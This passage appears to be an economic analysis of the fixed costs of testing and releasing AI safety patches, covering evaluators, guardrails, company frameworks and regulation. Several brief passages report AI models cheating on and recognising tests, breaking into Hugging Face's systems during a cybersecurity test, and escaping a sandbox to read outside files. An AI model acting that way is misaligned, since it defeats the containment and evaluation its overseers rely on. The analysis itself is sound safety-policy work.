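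Outside evaluators often work to short deadlines. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect public statements about evaluators' access and spot-checked the results. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. In 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. By comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations.

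These periods are for new models and depend more on what companies allow than on what the tests require. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because companies grant access voluntarily. Companies that give outsiders only days to examine a new model are unlikely to give them weeks for each patch.

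Axios also reports a price for test material, a figure that is rarely published. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. A company could reuse the flaws to test many versions of a model until the flaws became public, so most of this cost would not recur with each change. It makes a testing programme more expensive but gives the company little reason to delay a particular patch.

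### Approval, paperwork and the customers' own tests

No public figures seem to exist for the cost of approving a patch. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group considered a report on GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before finding them sufficient. A patch to one classifier could presumably get a shorter review, but somebody still has to prepare the evidence and somebody senior has to read it.

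Documentation can be very long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the system card for those models at more than 200 pages. But a company can reuse earlier documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its risk assessment on the one for Claude Fable 5, because Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. A company can also rely on earlier documents when it releases a patch, unless a law or its own policy requires a new assessment.

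A business that has built a product on an AI model needs to test the product again after a patch, because a stricter classifier can break it by blocking harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's classifiers at any time, so any outside score that includes them describes "a moving target". A customer's own test results can go out of date for the same reason.

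Customers' re-testing could be the largest cost. If 10,000 business customers each spend one hour on checks, together they spend twice as long as OpenAI's red-teamers spent on GPT-5. But the AI company doesn't pay for those hours, and it notices them only when customers complain, ask for help or leave. The manufacturer in Zbaracki and colleagues' study, by contrast, bore most of its customer costs itself. An AI company that ignores its customers' testing costs will count a smaller K than its patches impose on everyone combined.

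### Cisco's fast rules and slow models

The cost of a patch depends heavily on which part of the system it changes. The best public evidence comes from Cisco, which sells a guardrail, a filter that businesses put around their AI applications to block malicious requests and harmful answers. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the company updates the guardrail. They all work for Cisco, so this is the company's own account.

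The simplest part of the guardrail is a set of signatures, which are rules that match known patterns of text. A new signature passes through three environments. In the first, software runs it against every prompt in Cisco's database, and staff inspect how the results have changed. In the second, Cisco scans a large set of prompts with the complete guardrail. The other parts haven't changed, so the software looks up their earlier scores instead of recomputing them. Swanda and colleagues describe the process as "fairly fast and low cost". In the third, Cisco releases the signature gradually to customers.

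The guardrail also contains detection models, which are AI classifiers that can recognise an attack in unfamiliar wording. Updating one of them takes eight steps, over several days to weeks:

1. Engineers create a new version of the guardrail.
2. They install it next to the current version in a test environment.
3. They run it on a selected set of prompts.
4. Security analysts and the model's developers review where the two versions disagree.
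5. They adjust the signatures to correct any systematic errors.
6. They run the new version in production in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect on customers.
7. They analyse what it would have blocked.
8. They move customers over gradually, and can move them back at once.

Cisco takes this long because retraining a model can change its decisions about requests unrelated to the attack. If customers send a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a guardrail that wrongly blocks even one harmless request in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, ten for every real attack. Swanda and colleagues cite cases where security vendors' faulty updates broke their customers' critical systems.

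Cisco installs each new version beside the old one instead of overwriting it, and moves customers across when the tests are complete. Engineers can meanwhile release ordinary software corrections without waiting for the long tests of the detection models, because a new version can't disturb customers still on the old one. Cisco had to build this platform and must pay to run two versions at once, but each release is now cheaper and safer. To some extent, then, a company can spend money to lower K.

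Cisco can also release a signature quickly to block a new attack while it retrains the detection model, much as a firm in Ball and Mankiw's model can make a special price change between regular dates. The signature is a weaker fix than retraining, since an attacker can often get past it by rewording the request.

Anthropic has also quickly changed a safeguard outside the model's weights. When it released Fable 5, it planned to weaken the model's help with developing advanced AI models in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. After strong public criticism, it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong. Anthropic now openly sends these requests to an older model, as it already did with requests that triggered the other classifiers. Reusing this existing mechanism must have helped.

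A change to the weights requires the most testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant explains that the company evaluates the base model without the safeguards around it. Those results stay valid if the company introduces a new classifier, but all of them need rechecking if it changes the weights.

### A patch that trains in under two hours

A cheaper way of changing a model's behaviour might avoid this problem. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) leave the model's weights unchanged and use a safer model's answers to train a short prefix, equivalent to 50 tokens, which the software adds to the start of every request. On Llama-2-7B, a small open model with seven billion weights, the prefix cut the share of provocative prompts that drew a toxic reply from 92.5% to 18.3%.

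Training the prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with about 96 for retraining the model. This comparison slightly overstates the saving in computing time, because the 96 hours produced the safer model that the prefix learned from. A company without such a model would need to find or train one. The prefix also used far fewer training examples than the retraining did. When Arif and colleagues trained a more conventional add-on with the same examples as the prefix, it took 2 to 2.3 hours, so most of the saving came from using less data.

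The saving also matters little to the menu-cost argument, because it only reduces the cost of making the patch. At the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for a fast chip, training the prefix costs about $4 and full retraining about $240. Both are less than the price of many agent tests. Training a much larger model costs more, but for models of this size, the patch is already cheap to make, and K consists of the costs that come afterward.

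The prefix needs nearly as much re-testing as new weights would, because it affects every answer the model gives and only testing can reveal how much it harms a particular model. Arif and colleagues checked the toxicity patch with a standard test of general knowledge. The scores of two Llama models fell by less than one percentage point. But the score of a third model, Aya-23-8B, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%.

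Later patches can also undo earlier ones. In a further experiment on Llama-2-7B, the toxicity prefix cut the share of prompts that got a toxic reply from 100% to 43%. Arif and colleagues then trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias and to refuse harmful requests, and the share rose to 85%. It was 93% when separate prefixes were used together and 99% when the three were averaged.

A company that patches this way has to repeat the tests for every earlier patch, so testing costs more with each release. If each patch adds one test, releasing 20 patches one at a time takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tests. Releasing them in four batches of five takes 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50. This gives the company a reason to batch patches even when each one is tiny. With automated tests at $30 each, the saving is trivial, but it would matter if each test needed a week of expert work.

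If the prefix causes trouble, the company can remove it and have exactly the old model back, which limits the harm from a mistake.

### Patches and price changes compared

The table compares each step with its nearest equivalent among the physical, managerial and customer costs of changing a price. The comparisons are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody seems to have measured these costs for a patch.

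| Cost of a patch | Nearest cost of a price change | Paid at every change? | Same for small and large changes? | Can several changes share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Physical: checking the new price tags | Yes | Mostly, within one layer | Yes |
| Expert red-teaming | Managerial: gathering information | If the company chooses | No | Partly |
| Outside evaluators | None | If the company chooses or a rule requires it | No | Yes |
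| Buying test material | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-off | Managerial: deciding on the price | Usually | No, but there is a minimum | Yes |
| Documentation | Physical: printing the price list | Usually | Partly | Partly |
| Staged release and monitoring | Physical: replacing tags, correcting mistakes | Yes | Mostly, within one layer | Yes |
| Customers' own checks | Customer: explaining and negotiating | Yes, by the customers | Partly | Yes |

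The following figures are invented but plausible. A classifier patch might need 3,000 agent runs, 100 hours of red-teaming, and another 100 hours for approval, documentation and monitoring the release. At $200 an hour, the staff would cost $40,000, and the runs would cost $5,500. A change to the weights that needed as much testing as a launch might cost $1 million for red-teaming and $36,000 for agent tests. In both cases most of the money goes on staff, and the agent runs are a small part of the total, as printing was of the manufacturer's costs in Zbaracki and colleagues' study.

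The fixed cost is probably well under the full $45,500 for the classifier. The automated tests, the release and a minimum of review would cost about the same for any change to that classifier. The cost of most of the red-teaming, and of any long argument about approval, would depend on how risky the change looked. If half of the staff time is fixed, K is about $25,000. That is small for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model, the range that Hugging Face gives for the largest ones. Staff time may be scarcer than money if the people who would test the patch are busy testing the next model.

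The larger difficulty for the menu-cost model is that K varies greatly between layers, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Within a layer it is roughly fixed, because every change requires the same tests. An AI company can often make an urgent fix at lower cost by blocking an attack with a rule or a classifier and leaving the weights unchanged until the next release, whereas a restaurant owner has no cheaper way to print an urgent price change. Using a single K for all safety patches would therefore overstate the delay in patching weaknesses that can be handled in an outer layer.

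Batching changes into one release adds work when a test fails. If a release with eight changes fails, engineers have to find the change responsible. Testing half of the remaining changes at a time takes three more rounds, and longer if the fault comes from two changes together. Because of this extra testing, an AI company can save less by batching than a restaurant that prints one menu. It can still save more than the supermarkets in Levy and colleagues' study, since one round of tests covers the whole system.

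Some safety spending doesn't belong in the table. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorised actions, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI pays this cost every day whether or not it patches anything, so it gives the company no reason to delay a patch.

### Cheaper tests and harder tests

Automation is making many tests cheaper. For Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers for a new round of red-teaming. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks to compare the model's behaviour with its predecessor's, which people could hardly have done by hand. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, so the same test costs less each year.

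Researchers have also found ways to shrink the tests. Hugging Face describes methods that cut the computing for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the reduction is at best a factor of 2 to 3.5. These methods are less useful for patches, because a company that has just patched a model needs to find rare failures, not rank the model against others. By the same calculation as before, 100 test requests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

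More capable models also need harder tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more computing an agent needs to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cybersecurity task that one recent model could reliably complete rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Testing only at the lower limit would have badly underestimated that model. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. If this works, testing costs would rise more slowly.

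Testing also requires harder tasks as models improve. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build new ones. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested, which means more work for the people who check the results. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

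Most of these harder tests measure what a model is able to do. A new rule or classifier doesn't change that, so a company can add one without repeating the tests. K is therefore probably falling for rules and classifiers and rising for changes to the weights of the most capable models. If so, companies have a growing incentive to block a weakness with a rule or classifier and leave the model's underlying behaviour unchanged until the next major release. That is a sensible response to an urgent problem, but anyone who gets past the block can still exploit the weakness.

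### Accidents during testing

Unlike printing a menu, testing an AI system can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them only on 28 August. Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

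The risk of an accident adds to the expected cost of each round of testing. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 million in damage adds $10,000. The risk is close to zero when a company only checks whether a classifier blocks a list of requests, and much higher when it gives a capable model hacking tools and a difficult target. The risk therefore raises the cost of changing the weights far more than the cost of changing a filter. Some of the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on making its tests safe.

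## Which changes require re-testing

A company can skip any test that no rule requires, so the fixed cost of a patch, K, depends partly on what the law and the company's own safety policy require after a change. Most of the published rules apply when a model becomes more capable or more dangerous, and a patch that only strengthens the safeguards doesn't make it either. If the rules instead required a full round of tests after every change, K would be large and the company could do little to reduce it.

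### Anthropic's policy before and after its rewrite

Many leading AI companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and from May 2025 to February 2026 it followed version 2.2. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed comprehensive tests once it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through them. Either of two conditions was enough:

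- The model performed as if the company had trained the earlier one with at least four times as much computing. Anthropic calls this measure effective compute, because it counts better algorithms as well as more computing.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

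The comprehensive tests required staff to work out how someone might misuse the model, test whether it had the skills needed for that misuse, and forecast how much its results would improve before the next round. Staff then wrote a report for the chief executive, ideally within about a month.

A safety patch could hardly trigger this re-testing. A new classifier doesn't increase effective compute, and Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar, regardless of how many patches it released. The company also ran these tests on versions of the model without safety mechanisms, so the results stayed valid when the safeguards changed.

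The policy's rules for safeguards gave Anthropic more reason to patch quickly than to wait. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic had to show that it would find and correct jailbreaks promptly, and the policy mentions rapid patching as one way to do this. Executives had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, but shipping thirty patches in that year didn't require more than one renewal. If the required safeguards weren't ready, executives could approve a faster substitute, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model.

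Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, instead of one for each release. Between reports, it requires a separate analysis only when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the newest version listed on 2 December was 3.4, in force since July.

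Anthropic generally reports noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report. It also commits to trying hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Weakening a safeguard could break that commitment, while strengthening one adds at most a few paragraphs to a report the company must write anyway.

None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy is about cyberattacks, so patches to the cybersecurity classifiers are even less likely to trigger a new report. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces broader safeguards against new ways of breaking widely used encryption. Nothing in the policy requires a new report before such a change.

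Anthropic also sets the interval between tests itself and does not need a regulator's permission to change it. The first version of its policy required a round every three months. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round three days late, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The longer interval also meant fewer and larger rounds of testing, much like the best response under Zhang and Esposito's formula when each round becomes more expensive.

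### Promises from other companies

Other companies commit to less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including how often each company promises to test its models. Anthropic scored 100% on that criterion because its policy at the time specified both a time interval and an increase in compute. The Korean company Naver, which promised tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, scored 90%. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

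Companies that promise to re-test a model already in use usually promise it for updates that improve the model. Amazon promises in its framework to run new tests before major updates that could meaningfully enhance a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

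OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers updates as well as new models, but mainly those that might reach a new level of dangerous capability or make an earlier report out of date. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels, High and Critical. An internal safety group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient for each, and management makes the final decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says the company can reopen an assessment when new data appears. A newly discovered jailbreak could presumably lead OpenAI to do so, whether or not it had a patch.

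OpenAI's terms may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. Each company decides for itself when a patched safeguard is good enough, and therefore how much testing that decision requires.

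### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

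A public chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, but an agent that interviews job applicants, like the one Zhang and Esposito studied, probably would be. If a patch to the underlying model changed how the agent treated applicants, the agent's operator, not the model's developer, might have to repeat the assessment and pay for it. The operator can reduce this risk by describing likely patches in the original assessment, and some medical-device regulators offer a similar option. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027.

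Separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Under a rough threshold in its guidelines, a business that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Safety patches such as Arif and colleagues' short prefix use far less. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the layers around the model.

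The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to patches. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a Model Report for each of its most powerful models, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation, such as a large gain in capability or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

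A patch that only strengthens safeguards does not undermine the explanation a company has given regulators, but the weakness it corrects might. For example, suppose a company tells regulators that its classifiers stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, then learns of a jailbreak that gets past them. It may have to revise its report whether or not it releases a patch, so holding back the patch would not avoid that cost. In the menu-cost model, by contrast, a restaurant that keeps its old prices avoids the cost of printing new menus.

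The code also has a shortcut for models that are no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed, which the final text of July 2025 calls "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article published by the OECD, discusses an earlier draft that used the term "safely derived models" and suggests treating updates in the same way. A company using the shortcut for a patched model would pay the small fixed cost of running the quick tests.

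Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A company could count retraining a classifier as a substantial modification, but it has little reason to.

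Companies risk fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised full re-testing after every patch would turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The law therefore makes promises more credible but gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI's internal framework remains in place for practices that go beyond the law.

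| Rule | When it applies | What the company must do | Does a patch that only strengthens safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Run comprehensive capability tests | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, or for a much more capable or riskier model | Publish a Risk Report or a separate analysis | No |
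| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Possible new level of dangerous capability, or an outdated earlier report | Assess capabilities and safeguards again | Rarely |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Meaningful new capabilities or better performance | Assess the risks again | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Repeat the conformity assessment | Possibly |
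| EU code of practice | Serious doubt about the case for acceptable risk | Update the Model Report | No, but the weakness might |
| California's SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | Publish a transparency report | The company decides |

### Just below the line

A threshold makes some changes cheap to test and others expensive. Suppose a light round of testing costs $45,000 and a full round costs $1 million, close to the invented figures used earlier for a classifier patch and a change to the weights. A company could save money by splitting one large update into as many as 22 small ones and testing each lightly. It could also trim an update to fall just short of the threshold, or describe an improvement in the model's abilities as a bug fix.

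Whether splitting works depends on which earlier version the company uses for comparison. Suppose a company fully tests a model, then releases three updates that each improve it as much as a 1.6-fold increase in compute. None of them is a fourfold improvement on the version before it, but the third is more than a fourfold improvement on the tested version, because 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used the last fully tested model for comparison, so splitting would not have avoided re-testing. SB 53 lets the company choose the comparison.

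Once an update crosses the threshold and needs a full round of testing, adding another change costs little more, so the company has an incentive to include every change that is ready. A threshold should therefore produce many small updates, a few very large ones, and not much in between.

If the threshold for re-testing measures capability, a safety patch released alone needs only light testing, but the same patch has to wait for the full round if the company includes it in a major upgrade. This gives the company a reason to release the patch separately and soon, the opposite of what the menu-cost hypothesis predicts. Testing costs that don't come from the rule may still favour waiting.

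Companies seem to announce few updates that are mainly about safety. *Proportional oversight* describes an analysis of 143 changelogs from five AI developers between October 2023 and January 2025. It found that 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1% could have increased large-scale risks through new features, greater capabilities or wider availability. Some safety patches presumably go unannounced, and others arrive inside larger updates, where a rule that requires re-testing for capability changes can delay them.

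The article proposes a full risk assessment for updates that expand what a model can do and a simpler one or none for minor improvements. It also proposes encouraging safety updates. This would keep K low for safety patches, but it depends on classifying each update correctly. Exempting safety patches completely would go too far, because a safety patch can itself do damage, as Arif and colleagues' toxicity patch did to one model.

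### Reports on a schedule

A periodic report avoids the threshold problem because its cost hardly depends on the number of patches. It can still be expensive. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models runs from page 17 to past page 80. If each report cost $1 million and the company wrote three a year, it would spend $3 million whether it released fifty patches or none. With fifty patches, the average would be $60,000 each, but one more patch would add almost nothing, and only that added cost matters when the company decides whether to release it.

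A reporting schedule could still affect when a company patches its models. Anthropic's reports cover its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A company that wants to report strong safeguards has a reason to finish its patches before that date, and slightly less reason to hurry just after it. This would be time-dependent adjustment, as when a firm revises its prices once a year. The effect is probably small for serious weaknesses, because an incident between reports would look worse than a late patch.

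However, a periodic report provides no check on a patch at release. If the patch breaks an earlier safeguard, readers may not find out for months. Continuous testing can fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announces that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system meant to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. If Anthropic can run the system again after each patch, re-evaluation will take less expert time, and K will fall for that type of classifier.

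### A proposal with three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall object that laws and policies use vague phrases such as "material change" without saying what they mean. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability.** The company has to run a full re-evaluation if a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set limit, adds a dangerous ability, or significantly alters how the model responds to a fixed set of safety prompts.
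- **Drift.** The company has to update its documentation if the system's answers to a large set of ordinary prompts move beyond a set limit, even though the model's name stays the same.
- **Component.** The company has to log and disclose any change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tool access or similar parts within a fixed period.

In the chatbot example, the new classifier blocks requests to track someone that are disguised as a scene for a play. The component trigger applies to any classifier change, but it requires only a log entry. The drift trigger might also apply if the new classifier blocks enough ordinary requests. Neither trigger would justify delaying the classifier's release by six weeks.

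The capability trigger could be a problem because a patch that makes a model refuse more harmful requests also changes its behaviour. Suppose the safety set contains 1,000 prompts, and the limit before a full re-evaluation is a change of five percentage points in the refusal rate. A patch that blocks 60 more harmful requests moves the rate by six points and requires re-evaluation, while a weaker patch that blocks only 40 more does not. The company would have a reason to release the weaker patch, or to release the stronger one in two halves, and users would have less protection in the meantime.

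Abraham and Bucknall offer their limits only as illustrations, and regulators could solve this problem by changing the measure. They could require a full re-evaluation only when the model refuses fewer harmful requests or many more harmless ones. A patch that blocked harmful requests accurately would then not need one, however strong it was.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that companies may tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere, a weakness that is harder to correct. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but expect this only to reduce the problem. New prompts would also require the company to test the old version again for comparison, which doubles the number of runs but is still cheap for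 short questions at a cent each.

Companies would probably resist the proposal, as Abraham and Bucknall expect, because it would bring compliance costs and audits and limit their freedom to make changes quietly. But most of the added cost would come from changes to what a model can do. For a typical safety patch, the main new duty would be the log entry.

### Who decides how large K is

The earlier estimate put the fixed cost of a classifier patch at about $25,000. Outside rules account for little of that. They may require the company to confirm that its published case for acceptable risk still holds, run some quick tests, and keep notes for its next report. If this took ten hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $2,000, less than a tenth of the total. The company chooses to pay for the rest, including most of the red-teaming and internal review.

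Outside rules matter more when a change to the weights also makes the model more capable. A company that has signed the EU code may then have to complete a full risk assessment before release, including several weeks for outside evaluators. The company still has a lot of influence over the cost, because it writes its own framework and is often the first to judge whether the change is large enough to require re-testing.

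Testing that a company chooses to do can still delay a patch. A careful company may test for a week because a faulty classifier would drive customers away, and the menu-cost model applies to that week just as it would if the law required the testing. But the remedy is different, because few of the rules apply to safety patches and exempting them from regulation would do little to speed them up. Faster testing tools, or a firm deadline for correcting serious weaknesses, would probably do more.

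Governments can still force a re-test in a particular case, as the US government did with its export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic's own policy would have let it release the new classifier without a new report.

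## How long a company would wait to patch under a fixed cost

A fixed cost of $25,000, the earlier estimate for a classifier patch, could delay a patch by months or hardly at all. The delay depends on how much the company loses while a weakness stays open and how soon other weaknesses turn up that the same release could fix.

The pricing model needs one change before it can be used to estimate how long a company would wait to patch. A price can be too high or too low, and the error can shrink by itself when the market moves back. Known weaknesses mostly accumulate, because each one stays until the company fixes it. A closer comparison is a shop deciding how often to order stock. Each delivery costs the same whatever its size, so the shop orders in bulk, but storing the goods also costs money. For the AI company, a release corresponds to a delivery, and the known weaknesses not yet fixed correspond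 to the stock.

### The best interval between releases

Suppose people report new weaknesses at a steady rate of *a* per week, and engineers quickly find a fix for each. (The letter *a* no longer stands for the width of the inaction band.) Until a release fixes it, each weakness costs the company *h* per week in complaints, lost customers and staff time. One release costs *K* and fixes every open weakness.

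If the company makes a release every T weeks, aT weaknesses arrive in between. A weakness reported just after a release waits nearly T weeks, and one reported just before the next release hardly waits at all, so the average wait is T/2. The loss between two releases is therefore aT × T/2 × h, or ahT²/2. Adding K and dividing by T gives the cost per week:

K/T + ahT/2

As with the inaction band, the sum is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives

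T = √(2K/(ah))

At this interval K equals ahT²/2, so the company patches when the loss accumulated since the last release equals the cost of a release.

In an invented example, a release costs $400,000, two weaknesses arrive each week, and each costs the company $4,000 a week until it is patched. The company's total cost is lowest if it releases every 10 weeks. Each release then fixes 20 weaknesses, and the company spends an average of $40,000 a week on releases and loses another $40,000 a week to open weaknesses. If a release cost $4,000, a hundredth as much, the best interval would be one week, a tenth as long, because the best interval is proportional to the square root of the release cost.

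With a fixed cost of $25,000, the company would patch every two and a half weeks, so the average fix would wait about nine days. At $1 million, the earlier figure for a change to the weights, the interval would be nearly 16 weeks. A fixed cost of the size estimated for classifiers therefore can't explain delays of several months unless the company loses very little from each weakness. If h were $400 instead of $4,000, the interval at $25,000 would be about eight weeks.

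The best interval is also hard to detect, because missing it adds little to the company's costs. In the $400,000 example, releasing every 13 weeks instead of every 10 raises the weekly cost by only 3.5%, and releasing every 20 weeks raises it by 25%. A company's real intervals could therefore differ a good deal from the formula's even if the company takes K into account.

### Jailbreaks that do the same job

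The formula adds up the losses from separate weaknesses, which is reasonable if one exposes private data and another helps stalkers. It is less reasonable for jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one that works. If five jailbreaks all unlock the same answers, fixing four of them may achieve little.

In the extreme case, the company loses h per week whenever at least one jailbreak is open, however many there are. A release that fixes them all prevents that loss until somebody finds the next one, which takes 1/a weeks on average, so the release is worth h/a. The company should patch as soon as the first jailbreak appears if K is less than h/a, and never patch if K is more. With two new jailbreaks a week and a loss of $4,000 a week, a release prevents an average of half a week's losses, or $2,000, so even a release that costs $4,000 isn't worth making.

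Most real cases probably lie in between. Jailbreaks differ in how much skill they take, and fixing the easy ones leaves attackers with the slow and expensive ones, which Anthropic said was its aim with Fable 5. But the extreme case shows that a high fixed cost can lead a company to neglect patching, not just to patch in large batches.

### A fault too serious to hold

Some weaknesses cost far more than $4,000 a week, and one of these may justify an immediate release. If the company waits another week, it loses whatever its open weaknesses cost during that week. But it also postpones the next release and everything after it by a week, which saves the average weekly cost, $80,000 in the first example. The company should therefore make a release as soon as its open weaknesses together cost $80,000 a week.

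After 10 weeks, twenty ordinary weaknesses together reach the limit of $80,000 a week, but a single severe one can reach it on the day someone reports it. After five weeks, ten ordinary weaknesses already cost $40,000 a week, so one more that costs $40,000 a week is enough to justify a special release. If the fixed cost K is $25,000, the limit is only $20,000 a week, and much less serious weaknesses justify a special release.

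Publicity can turn an ordinary weakness into a severe one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research on ordinary software, which found that attacks increase in the short run both when someone discloses a flaw and when the vendor releases a patch. A patch can show attackers where the flaw is before many customers have installed it. A company that runs its own chatbot faces less of this risk because it can change the classifier for everyone at once. But h can rise overnight if someone posts the jailbreak on a popular forum. Waiting does the least harm while few people know about the weakness, which is also when outsiders are least likely to notice the delay.

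### Adding patches to a planned upgrade

The analysis so far assumes that the company makes releases only to fix weaknesses. AI companies also release upgrades for commercial reasons, and adding a finished patch to an upgrade that is already going through tests costs almost nothing. The company then only has to decide whether to make another release between upgrades.

If upgrades come every L weeks, weaknesses cost the company ahL²/2 from one upgrade to the next. An extra safety release halfway would save half of that, so it is worth making only if the saving is more than K. This requires L to be at least 1.4 times the interval that would be best without upgrades. In the $400,000 example, that is about 14 weeks, so a company that would otherwise patch every 10 weeks would make no separate safety releases if it released an upgrade every 12. At $25,000, an extra release is worthwhile once upgrades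 are more than three and a half weeks apart.

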